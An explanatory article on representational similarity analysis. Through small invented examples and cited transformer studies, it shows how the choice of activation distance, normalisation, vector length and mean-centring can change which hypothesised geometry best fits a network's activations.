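# How the choice of distance between activations changes which hypothesised geometry fits a neural network best

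## Comparing rival hypotheses with one set of activations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for testing hypotheses about how a neural network, biological or artificial, arranges information internally. A researcher measures the distances between the network's internal responses to different situations, then checks whether those distances follow the pattern a hypothesis predicts. Neuroscientists developed the method for brain recordings. Researchers also use it to test whether an artificial network has formed an internal model of a domain, such as a board game, the calendar or the layout of a building.

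RSA can use different measures of distance between activations. Analysts commonly use Euclidean, cosine, correlation or Mahalanobis distance, and the choice can change which hypothesis best fits the same activations. The following invented example shows how, and is small enough to check by hand.

### Four steps from states to scores

The first step is to choose the *states*, which are the conditions that the hypotheses distinguish, such as board positions, months or rooms. For example, a small network might learn to predict what an agent will see as it walks through a building with four rooms, A, B, C and D. One hypothesis is that the rooms lie along a corridor, with doors from A to B, B to C and C to D. The rival hypothesis adds a door from D to A, so that the rooms form a ring. Each hypothesis is a *formal world model*, an explicit mathematical description of the states and the relations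 between them. Here the description is a graph, with rooms as nodes and doors as edges.

A careless choice of states can make the comparison misleading. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) imagine an experimenter who looks for a neural response to the ripeness of apples, but uses only a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not. The experimenter could then mistake a response to colour for one to ripeness. Similarly, if A and D were the only brightly lit rooms, the distances between activations might reflect the lighting rather than the doors.

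Next the researcher feeds the network many inputs that place the agent in room A, records the activation of every unit in one layer, and averages each unit's values across the inputs. The resulting list of numbers, one per unit, is the *activation vector* for that state. It is also a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The invented layer has four units, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands in a real layer.

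| Room | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| A | (3, −3, 0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| C | (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| D | (0, 0, −3, 3) |

In the third step, she computes the distance between every pair of vectors. With *k* states there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so four rooms give six distances and twelve months would give 66. The table of these distances is called the *activation dissimilarity matrix*.

The last step uses a table of distances for each hypothesis, called its *hypothesis geometry*. Here, each distance is the number of doors on the shortest walk between two rooms. The tables for the corridor and the ring differ only in the distance between A and D, which is three doors in the corridor and one in the ring.

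| Pair | Corridor | Ring | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 4.47 | 1 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 | 5.66 | 2 |
| A–D | 3 | 1 | 6.00 | 1 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |
| B–D | 2 | 2 | 5.66 | 2 |
| C–D | 1 | 1 | 4.47 | 1 |

A *comparison score* then summarises in one number how well a hypothesis geometry matches the activation dissimilarity matrix. Here, the score is the Pearson correlation over the six pairs. Under Euclidean distance the corridor scores 0.74 and the ring 0.50, so the researcher would report that the network has learned a corridor. Under cosine distance, with the same network and recordings, the corridor scores 0.32 and the ring a perfect 1.00.

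The procedure builds on an idea from the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. In 1970 they argued that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. They called this match between the relations among things and the relations among their representations second-order isomorphism. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, used it as the basis of an analysis framework for neuroscience. Their difficulty was that nobody knows which unit of a computational model corresponds to which neuron, or to which small volume of tissue in a brain scan. Dissimilarity matrices can be compared without knowing this, because their rows and columns are states, which are the same for both systems. One could instead fit a linear map from the units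 of one system to those of the other, but Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, points out that such a map needs an impractically large number of parameters. It also can't be fitted for a hypothesis like the corridor, which is a graph and has no units.

### Activation distance and comparison score

The procedure uses two measures of similarity, which are easy to confuse because correlation and cosine can serve as either. An activation distance compares two activation vectors, so the correlation distance between rooms A and B is computed over the network's units. A comparison score evaluates a hypothesis by comparing two complete tables of distances, so a Pearson correlation used as the score is computed over pairs of rooms. If a paper reports only "we used correlation", readers can't tell whether it means the distance, the score or both.

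The two choices are independent of each other. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, designed their statistical tests to work with any dissimilarity measure and any comparison score. Three scores are common:

- The cosine between the two lists of distances. It ignores the overall scale, but takes zero seriously: a predicted distance of 0 should correspond to a measured distance of 0.
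- Pearson correlation, which is the same calculation after subtracting the average distance from each list. Adding a constant to every distance leaves it unchanged.
- Spearman correlation, which replaces each distance by its rank in the list and then computes Pearson correlation on the ranks.

Which score suits a study depends on how specific the hypothesis's predictions are. Counting doors puts the distances in a definite order, but saying that two doors should mean exactly twice the activation distance of one would be a further, strong claim. The choice also depends on noise. If noise is independent and equally strong for every state, it adds the same constant, on average, to every squared Euclidean distance. That constant distorts the cosine score but, on average, barely changes the Pearson score.

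For the four rooms, the scores come out as follows, with the corridor before the stroke and the ring after it.

| Activation distance | Pearson score | Spearman score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.83 / 0.52 | 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Cosine | 0.32 / 1.00 | 0.45 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |

The Spearman scores in the first two rows are identical because the score depends only on how the distances rank the pairs of activations. If one activation distance *d*′ is a strictly increasing function of another, *d*′ = *f*(*d*), both rank the pairs in the same order, so each hypothesis gets the same score under *d* and *d*′. Taking the square, square root or logarithm of a distance therefore doesn't change any Spearman score.

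Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance matters even with a rank-based score, because it changes the order of the pairs. A–D is larger than A–C under Euclidean distance (6.00 against 5.66) but smaller under cosine distance (1 against 2), so no increasing function can turn the Euclidean distances into the cosine distances. In this example, which hypothesis wins depends on the activation distance and not on the score. In other data, the choice of score can also change the winner.

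Hypotheses that come from small graphs predict many equal distances (the ring has only two distinct values for six pairs), and Spearman correlation tends to favour hypotheses with ties. Schütt and colleagues introduced an alternative, ρₐ, the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties. Under Euclidean distance, ρₐ is 0.86 for the corridor and 0.34 for the ring, so the corridor still fits better. However, a perfect match can now score below 1, as the ring does under cosine distance, where its ρₐ is 0.69.

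The other complication is that a transformation that increases in some places and stays flat in others never reverses the order of two pairs, but it creates new ties, which can change a rank score. Lin uses such a transformation, setting all distances below a lower threshold to 0 and all those above an upper threshold to 1, with a straight line in between. The motive is that two states far apart are already almost perfectly distinguishable, so more distance between them means little.

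The entries of the matrix are not independent observations, whichever score is used. An error in the vector for room A shifts the distances A–B, A–C and A–D together. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) compared methods for choosing between hypotheses on simulated data and found that RSA comes close to the best attainable power only when the analysis takes these dependencies into account. To judge how well a difference between two scores would generalise to new states, Schütt and colleagues resample whole states, with all their distances, instead of single entries. Four rooms are far too few for such a test and serve only to show the arithmetic.

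### The four distances and what leaves them unchanged

Let *x* and *y* be two activation vectors with *n* coordinates. Their inner product, *x*·*y*, is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the length, or norm, of *x* is ‖*x*‖ = √(*x*·*x*). *Pattern centring* subtracts the average of *x*'s coordinates from each of them, which gives the vector *x̃*. Let Σ be a covariance matrix, which records how strongly the activations vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together.

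| Distance | Formula | Rotation | Same positive factor for all vectors | Separate positive factor for each vector | Shift of the origin | Invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | ‖*x* − *y*‖ | unchanged | multiplied by the factor | changes | unchanged | changes |
| Cosine | 1 − *x*·*y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | changes | changes |
| Correlation | 1 − *x̃*·*ỹ* / (‖*x̃*‖ ‖*ỹ*‖) | changes | unchanged | unchanged | changes, with one exception | changes |
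| Mahalanobis | √((*x* − *y*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *y*)) | unchanged if Σ is re-estimated | unchanged if Σ is re-estimated | changes | unchanged | unchanged if Σ is re-estimated |

In the table, "changes" means that the distances generally change, though there can be exceptions for particular vectors or maps. Multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves all three comparison scores unchanged, so the "multiplied" in the Euclidean row never affects how the hypotheses rank.

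Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular, and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors for rooms A and C point in opposite directions, so their cosine distance is 2, even though A's vector is three times as long as C's.

Correlation distance is cosine distance after pattern centring. In the example, the coordinates of every vector add up to zero, so pattern centring does nothing and the two distances agree on all six pairs. They can differ when the coordinates have a non-zero average. This also explains the exception in the table. Adding the same constant to every coordinate doesn't change correlation distance, because pattern centring removes the constant, but any other shift of the origin can change it.

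Pattern centring also explains why correlation distance changes under rotation. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a correlation distance of 2. Rotate both by 45 degrees and the first becomes (0.71, 0.71). Its coordinates are now equal, so pattern centring reduces it to zero and its correlation with any other vector is undefined. Correlation distance therefore depends on which directions in activation space are the axes, while the other three distances do not, as long as Σ rotates with the data.

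Mahalanobis distance scales differences by the variation that the covariance matrix Σ describes, so a gap of a given size counts for less along a direction in which activations vary a lot. If Σ is the identity matrix, it reduces to Euclidean distance. It doesn't change under invertible linear maps, but only if the analyst re-estimates Σ from the transformed activations. Σ may describe the variation within states or across them, and these two choices scale differences quite differently. A cross-validated version corrects for noise and can return negative values.

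Schütt and colleagues prefer the word "dissimilarity" to "distance" because of those negative numbers. In mathematics, a *metric* is never negative, is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Euclidean distance meets all these conditions, and so does Mahalanobis distance without cross-validation when Σ is invertible. Cosine distance and correlation distance both fail the same two. For example, the cosine distance between (1, 0) and (2, 0) is zero, although they are different points. Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality. For three vectors of equal length at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each 45-degree step has distance 0.29 and the direct route has distance 1, so the detour is shorter.

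The second defect, that cosine distance can violate the triangle inequality, is easy to repair. On vectors scaled to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 1 + 1 − 2 *x*·*y*, which is twice the cosine distance. The square root of twice the cosine distance is therefore a Euclidean distance between directions and obeys the triangle inequality, as does the angle itself. Both are increasing functions of cosine distance, so the repair can change Pearson scores but not Spearman scores. Both still assign a distance of zero to (1, 0) and (2, 0), because they ignore vector length. Shortest-walk distances in a connected graph always form a true metric. When activations are compared with such a geometry, ignoring length may be a serious loss or no loss at all, depending on whether the length of an activation vector carries information about the state.

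### Where the activations come from

Researchers often apply these distances to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, for each token. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it to the vector. This addition can change the vector's length, so two states recorded at the same layer can have residual-stream vectors of very different lengths, as rooms A and B do.

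In most current designs, however, a layer does not work on the raw vector. A normalisation step comes first, usually one of two kinds. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMSNorm(*x*) = *g* ⊙ *x* / √((*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²)/*n*)

Here *g* is a learned vector of gains, one per coordinate, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. LayerNorm performs pattern centring first and adds a learned bias *b* at the end:

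LayerNorm(*x*) = *g* ⊙ *x̃* / √((*x̃*₁² + … + *x̃*ₙ²)/*n*) + *b*

Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero. With all gains equal to 1 and no bias, both operations give every vector the same length, √*n*. Room A becomes (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) and room C becomes (−1.41, 1.41, 0, 0), so their lengths, which differed threefold, are now equal.

Choosing where to record activations is therefore part of choosing a distance. After this normalisation, the Euclidean distances between the four rooms' vectors are 4.00 for A–C and B–D and 2.83 for the other four pairs. These distances fit the ring, whereas Euclidean distances on the raw residual stream fit the corridor. In a trained network, Euclidean distance after normalisation only approximately matches cosine or correlation distance, because the gains stretch some coordinates more than others and the bias adds the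 same vector to every state.

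## Euclidean and cosine distance when activations differ in length

In the four-room example, the pairs A–D and B–C have the same cosine distance. Under Euclidean distance, A and D are three times as far apart as B and C, because the vectors for A and D are three times as long. This difference helped the corridor fit best under Euclidean distance, since the corridor is the hypothesis that places A and D far apart.

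### Separating length from angle

Let *u* and *v* be two activation vectors with an angle θ between them. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

‖*u* − *v*‖² = ‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖² − 2‖*u*‖‖*v*‖ cos θ

Subtracting 2‖*u*‖‖*v*‖ and adding it back turns the right-hand side into

‖*u* − *v*‖² = (‖*u*‖ − ‖*v*‖)² + 2‖*u*‖‖*v*‖(1 − cos θ)

The first term depends only on the difference in length. The second is the cosine distance multiplied by twice the product of the lengths. A difference in length therefore adds to the Euclidean distance, and a given angle between two vectors adds more when the vectors are longer.

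If all states have the same length *r*, the squared Euclidean distance is 2*r*² times the cosine distance, so the two distances give identical Spearman scores. They also give identical Pearson scores if the analyst squares the Euclidean distances, but the Pearson scores can differ somewhat if she doesn't.

Euclidean and cosine distance are guaranteed to rank pairs of activations in the same order only if all the activations have the same length. Matching lengths within each pair is not enough, because two vectors 30 degrees apart have a squared Euclidean distance of 0.27 if both have length 1, but 2.41 if both have length 3.

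### Four states that either hypothesis can win

A second invented example has only two units, so that one can draw it on paper. Suppose a network receives readings from a lamp that is either red or green and either dim or bright. The four states have these activation vectors:

- *a* (dim red) = (1, 0)
- *b* (bright red) = (3, 0)
- *c* (dim green) = (0.866, 0.5)
- *d* (bright green) = (2.598, 1.5)

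The green vectors point 30 degrees away from the red ones, and the bright vectors are three times as long as the dim ones. Hypothesis D groups the states by direction, and so by colour, into {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. Hypothesis N groups them by norm, and so by brightness, into {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *d*}. Each hypothesis predicts a distance of 0 within a group and 1 between groups. The "length" and "angle" columns below show the two terms of the formula, which add up to the squared Euclidean distance.

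| Pair | D | N | Length term | Angle term | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*–*b* | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| *a*–*c* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| *a*–*d* | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 2.19 | 0.13 |
| *b*–*c* | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 2.19 | 0.13 |
| *b*–*d* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.41 | 1.55 | 0.13 |
| *c*–*d* | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

| Activation distance | Pearson score, D | Pearson score, N | Spearman score, D | Spearman score, N |
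|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −0.31 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

A researcher using Euclidean distance would conclude that the network arranges the states by brightness, while one using cosine distance would conclude that it arranges them by colour and does not encode brightness. The vectors encode both properties, but each distance gives more weight to one of them.

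How different must the lengths be for this to happen? Each hypothesis predicts two distances of 0 and four of 1, so the better Pearson score goes to the one whose two "zero" pairs have the smaller total distance. If the longer vectors are *r* times as long as the shorter ones, hypothesis D wins under Euclidean distance when

sin(θ/2) > (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1)

For D to fit better when the vectors differ threefold in length, the angle between them would have to exceed 60 degrees. At the example's 30 degrees, the ratio of lengths would have to be below 1.70. The exact thresholds are specific to this layout of four states, but they give a rough way to judge whether the lengths measured in real networks differ enough to matter.

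### How much lengths differ in real networks

Residual stream vectors tend to get longer with depth because each layer adds to them. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works through the simplest case, in which each layer adds an independent vector of length 1 and the sum after *L* layers has length about √*L*. Updates that point partly along the existing vector make it grow faster. This growth doesn't change any score if the researcher compares states at a single layer and they all grow by the same factor. It becomes a problem if she pools activations from several layers, or if some states grow more than others.

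Activations within a layer can be nearly equal in length. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, gave seven language models 40 closely matched prompts, each asking for a one-word answer, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The standard deviation of its length was only 2.3% to 3.6% of the mean. If one group of states were one standard deviation longer than the mean and another were one standard deviation shorter, the threshold angle at the top of that range would be about 4 degrees. On such data, switching between Euclidean and cosine distance would rarely change which geometry fits best.

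Activation lengths span a wider range when the text is more varied. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) reports typical lengths of 15 to 25 in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. For activations at the two ends of that range, the threshold is 29 degrees. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typing errors affect activations, gives a baseline angle of 34.6 degrees between different prompts, though not necessarily in the same model. Angles near the threshold therefore occur in practice, so the choice of distance could easily decide which geometry fits best.

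The largest differences in length come from the first token of a text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the length of this token's vector in six models of 410 million to 8 billion parameters, using 7,500 mathematical word problems. The length rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector is normally about 100 times as long as those of other tokens, which would put the threshold at 157 degrees. Specific layers cause this growth. When the researchers removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token, its vector stayed at most twice as long as the others.

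These extreme lengths have little to do with meaning. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they occur almost exclusively at first tokens and at delimiters such as full stops and newlines, and depend on a token's position rather than its identity. They also depend on the architecture. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest single coordinate was 17,536 in a baseline model, at the first token, and 378 in a version with gated attention, which lets the network scale down what attention adds.

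Suppose a researcher describes each state in a text and averages the activations over all the text's tokens. If the first token's activation has length 100 and the rest have length 1, then in a 100-token text the first contributes a vector of length 1 to the average, while the other 99 together contribute at most 0.99. In a 50-token text, the first token contributes a vector of length 2. The averages for different states would then differ in length partly because their descriptions differ in number of tokens. Leaving out the first token, or recording every state at the same kind of position, avoids this.

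### Word frequency and length

The names of states also differ in how common they are, and word frequency can affect an activation's length from the start of the residual stream, where it contains only the token's embedding (the learned vector that represents it). *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency, with a Spearman correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's coordinates. That variance is the squared length after pattern centring, divided by the number of coordinates.

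*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) shows a different pattern in OLMo-1B early in training. The input embeddings had barely moved from their starting lengths of about 0.8 to 1.0, whatever the token's frequency. In the output matrix, which turns the final vector into predictions, length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. A version of the model that used one matrix for both input and output had the same rise and fall.

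The correlation between token frequency and vector length can differ in sign even within a single model. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined a group of tokens that each stand for one byte of text. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was −0.65 for the input embeddings and 0.55 for the corresponding rows of the output matrix. Researchers therefore can't correct for frequency with a general rule and have to measure its effect in the model they are studying. All these figures are for embedding and output matrices, and the layers in between may shrink or enlarge the differences in length.

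### The argument that cosine distance is right because of RMSNorm

If lengths vary for reasons as incidental as position and frequency, ignoring them seems sensible. There is also a more principled argument for doing so, which starts from the architecture:

1. In most current transformers, every attention block and feed-forward block receives the residual stream through a normalisation step, and so does the final step that produces predictions.
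2. RMSNorm gives the same output for *x* and for α*x*, where α is any positive number, because α multiplies both the vector and the root mean square that divides it.
3. Two states whose vectors differ only in length therefore give the next block exactly the same input.
4. A difference that has no effect on the network's computation is not part of its internal model.
5. The activation distance between two such states should therefore be zero. Cosine distance meets this requirement and Euclidean distance doesn't.

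The first three steps are sound for this design, apart from the tiny constant under the root. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also notes that in networks that normalise each block's input, the computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its scale, so a coordinate can become very large without much effect on the next block. With LayerNorm, the same reasoning leads to correlation distance, because LayerNorm also subtracts each vector's mean (pattern centring).

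The argument is weak between its third and fourth steps. Two activations that give the next block identical input can still lead to different computation later, because the block adds its output to residual streams that still differ in length.

### Length affects how far the next update turns the vector

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) describes how a block that receives normalised input produces roughly the same update for a short vector and a long one with the same direction. The update therefore turns the short vector a lot and the long one only a little.

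In the lamp example, states *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (3, 0) have a cosine distance of 0, so the next block receives the same input for both and adds the same update, say (0, 1). The results are (1, 1) and (3, 1). The first has turned by 45 degrees and the second by 18, which leaves an angle of 27 degrees between them. Their cosine distance is now 0.11, nearly as large as the 0.13 between red and green. The difference in length at one layer has become a difference in direction at the next, and every later block receives it.

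How much a difference in length affects direction depends on how large the updates are relative to the vector. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured this ratio in Llama 3.1 70B and found that it drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays small until the last few layers. A difference in length may therefore change directions strongly in the early layers and only slowly in many of the later ones.

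Figliolia and Millidge designed an alternative architecture that removes the effect. It multiplies each update by the current length of the residual stream, so the direction after each layer depends only on the direction before it. If the vectors for two states differ only in length, their directions will stay identical through every layer. Length still matters at the final step, which multiplies the network's scores for possible next tokens by the accumulated length, so a longer vector gives a more confident prediction. The cosine distance between a confident state and an unsure one would be zero if they favoured the same tokens in the same proportions.

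### What happens when researchers change length or direction

Vardhan and Teja tested how much ordinary transformers depend on the length of their activations. In layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, they moved each residual stream vector by a fixed Euclidean distance, either by stretching or shrinking it or by rotating it in a random direction. Euclidean distance counts the two changes as equally large, so the experiment directly tests whether the network responds to them equally.

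For a displacement of 1, rotation raised the loss on next-token prediction by 0.368, while a change of length raised it by only 0.009. The ratio of the two increases shrank with larger displacements, to 5.4 at a displacement of 5. The order was reversed on a task where the network had to prefer sentences whose verb agrees with the subject, such as "the dogs run". Vardhan and Teja found that a displacement of 5 lowered accuracy on this task from 89.5% to 87.9% when it was a rotation, and to 69.1% when it was a change of length.

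For small displacements, Euclidean distance greatly overstates how much a change in length affects next-token prediction. Cosine distance ignores changes in length, but a larger one reduced the network's accuracy on agreement by 20 percentage points. Neither distance matches the network's behaviour on both next-token prediction and agreement.

The result from TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm where Pythia uses LayerNorm, counts even more against the argument. Small changes of length damaged its next-token prediction about five times as much as rotations of the same size. This is one small model that also differs from Pythia in other ways, so the normalisation step may not be the reason. But the result does show that one can't infer from the RMSNorm formula alone that length has no effect.

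In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation from GPT-2 models. They continued to train the models while replacing LayerNorm's division by each vector's own standard deviation with division by a fixed number, one block at a time. The final models predicted text almost as well as the originals, although their blocks now received information about length. However, the training penalised differences in standard deviation between positions, so the models may manage without the division partly because their vectors have become more alike in length. If so, Euclidean and cosine distance would also agree more closely.

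### Learned gains change the angles

Cosine distance on the raw residual stream also leaves out RMSNorm's learned gains *g*, and these can change which directions are closest. For example, *q* = (1, 0, 0) is 27 degrees from *p* = (1, 0.5, 0) and 22 degrees from *s* = (1, 0, 0.4), so *s* is closer. A gain of 3 on only the last coordinate increases the angle to *s* to 50 degrees and leaves the angle to *p* unchanged, so *p* becomes closer.

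One could measure cosine distance after applying the gains instead, but the result would depend on which layer's gains were used. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that both the overall size and the direction of the gain vector change with depth, and that a small set of outlier dimensions causes the change in direction. Baroni and colleagues also point out that one can fold the gains into the weights of the neighbouring layer without changing the network's function. The angle after the gains therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent versions of the network one uses.

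This objection applies to only part of the argument. Gains never separate two vectors that differ only in length, because multiplying their coordinates by *g* keeps them proportional. However, the gains do mean that RMSNorm gives no reason to prefer cosine distance to another measure that ignores length but weights the coordinates differently.

### No layer receives the average

RMSNorm rescales each activation separately, but researchers usually average activations over inputs first. Averaging first gives long activations more influence over the direction of the average, even though the next block receives all of them at the same scale. Suppose a state has two inputs, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 3). Their average is (0.5, 1.5), which lies 72 degrees from the first and 18 degrees from the second. If both are scaled to length 1 before averaging, the average lies 45 degrees from each.

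Averaging can also create differences in length that the individual activations don't have. Suppose half the inputs for the dim red lamp produce the activation (1, 2.83) and the other half produce (1, −2.83), while every input for the bright red lamp produces (3, 0). All these activations have length 3, so brightness doesn't affect their length. The dim red average is still (1, 0), but it is short because the activations point in different directions and their second coordinates cancel. Cosine distance between the averages is 0, yet each dim red activation is 71 degrees from the bright red one. The RMSNorm argument would not support calling these states identical, since no block receives similar inputs for them.

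To reflect what the blocks receive, a researcher can average the cosine distances between every pair of single inputs, which here gives 0.67 instead of 0. This average is also above zero between a state and itself if the activations for its inputs differ in direction, so it measures the spread within states as well as the separation between them.

### When length carries the state

Published comparisons suggest that direction usually carries most of the information. Vardhan and Teja trained a simple classifier to identify a word's part of speech from a Pythia activation. It was right 82.3% of the time with the full vector, 81.6% with direction alone and 29.7% with length alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. In *Latent Undertow*, a typing error in a token rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and barely changed its length.

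Length also made little difference in a large comparison of sentence embeddings. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 text encoders on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had judged for similarity or a related property. The Spearman correlation was only 0.0002 lower with Euclidean distance than with cosine distance on encoders whose variance is well spread over directions, and 0.006 lower on those where it is concentrated in a few. Several of the encoders already scale their output to length 1, so for them the two distances had to agree. Sentence similarity is also a broad target, so this result doesn't show that length is irrelevant to a particular variable in a world model.

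Such a variable might be a quantity like brightness, a count or a degree of certainty. A network could represent it as distance from the origin along one direction, and cosine distance would then miss it completely. Evidence for this in language models is weak. Vardhan and Teja found that words deeper in a sentence's grammatical structure have longer activation vectors, but the correlation was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in length. Length also depends on the choice of origin, so an offset shared by all activations can hide this kind of code or create the appearance of one.

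If Euclidean distance supports a hypothesis and cosine distance doesn't, the researcher can check whether length alone explains the result by scoring the hypothesis against a table of the differences in length, |‖*u*‖ − ‖*v*‖|. A high score shows that the hypothesis fits the lengths, but not why the lengths differ. Word frequency is an obvious alternative explanation, and it can be tested as a hypothesis geometry too. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) did this with words' frequency ranks and found that the match with the embeddings improved steadily during training. Since frequent words also tend to have particular grammatical functions, the comparison couldn't establish whether frequency or grammatical function was responsible.

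Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. In the lamp example, the researcher could shrink the bright red vector to the length of the dim red one, run the rest of the network, and check its predictions. If the network now predicts what would follow a dim red lamp, length encodes brightness and cosine distance ignores part of the state. If the predictions stay the same, the difference in length that gave hypothesis N its high Euclidean score doesn't affect how the network uses that state.

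## Correlation distance and the two ways of subtracting a mean

The length of an activation vector and its angle to another vector both depend on where zero is. Researchers often shift activations by "subtracting the mean" before they compute distances. This phrase can refer to either of two operations, which remove different things from the data and can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Pattern centring and state centring

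The activations form a table with one row per state and one column per unit. Pattern centring subtracts each row's average from every entry in that row, so every row adds up to zero. *State centring* does the same for columns, so every column adds up to zero. To see the difference, suppose the network in the lamp example has a third unit whose activation is 20 in every state.

| State | With the third unit | After pattern centring | After state centring |
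|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (dim red) | (1, 0, 20) | (−6, −7, 13) | (−0.87, −0.5, 0) |
| *b* (bright red) | (3, 0, 20) | (−4.67, −7.67, 12.33) | (1.13, −0.5, 0) |
| *c* (dim green) | (0.87, 0.5, 20) | (−6.26, −6.62, 12.88) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| *d* (bright green) | (2.60, 1.5, 20) | (−5.43, −6.53, 11.97) | (0.73, 1, 0) |

State centring removes the third unit's constant value, but it also shifts the other two units' values by 1.87 and 0.5. Pattern centring leaves the third unit far from zero in every state.

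Pattern centring can erase part of the difference between two states. If *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages of the coordinates of *x* and *y*, then

‖*x̃* − *ỹ*‖² = ‖*x* − *y*‖² − *n*(*x̄* − *ȳ*)²

The last term is the part of the difference that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), the direction in which all units rise or fall together. Pattern centring can change the Euclidean distance, but state centring can't, because it subtracts the same vector from *x* and *y* and so leaves *x* − *y* unchanged. Correlation distance already includes pattern centring, so doing it beforehand has no effect, but state centring can change the result.

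The two operations are easy to mix up because their names in the literature are similar. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013), the "mean pattern" is the average over conditions, so subtracting it is state centring. Subtracting "the mean of each pattern" would be pattern centring. *A Unifying Model for Discordant and Concordant Results in Human Neuroimaging Studies* (Revsine, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compares six brain-imaging experiments, two of which applied both operations. It also notes that z-scoring each measurement channel over time, a common preparation step, implies centring across conditions.

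### A common offset makes cosine distance follow Euclidean distance

As before, hypothesis D groups the states by colour and hypothesis N groups them by brightness. The third unit carries no information about the lamp. Adding it leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged but reverses the result under cosine distance.

| Activation distance | Pearson score, D | Pearson score, N | Spearman score, D | Spearman score, N |
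|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, with or without the third unit or state centring | −0.31 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Cosine, original two units | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Cosine, with the third unit | −0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Cosine, after state centring | −0.29 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Correlation, with the third unit | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| Correlation, with the third unit, after state centring | −0.16 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.83 |

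The third unit adds a *common offset*, a vector that all the activations share and that places the whole cloud of points away from zero. Call the offset *o*, so that the two activations are *o* + *u* and *o* + *v*, and suppose *u* and *v* are perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (‖*o*‖² + *u*·*v*) / √((‖*o*‖² + ‖*u*‖²)(‖*o*‖² + ‖*v*‖²))

If the offset is much longer than *u* and *v*, the square root is close to ‖*o*‖² + (‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖²)/2. Subtracting the cosine from 1 then gives

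1 − cos θ ≈ ((‖*u*‖² + ‖*v*‖²)/2 − *u*·*v*) / ‖*o*‖² = ‖*u* − *v*‖² / (2‖*o*‖²)

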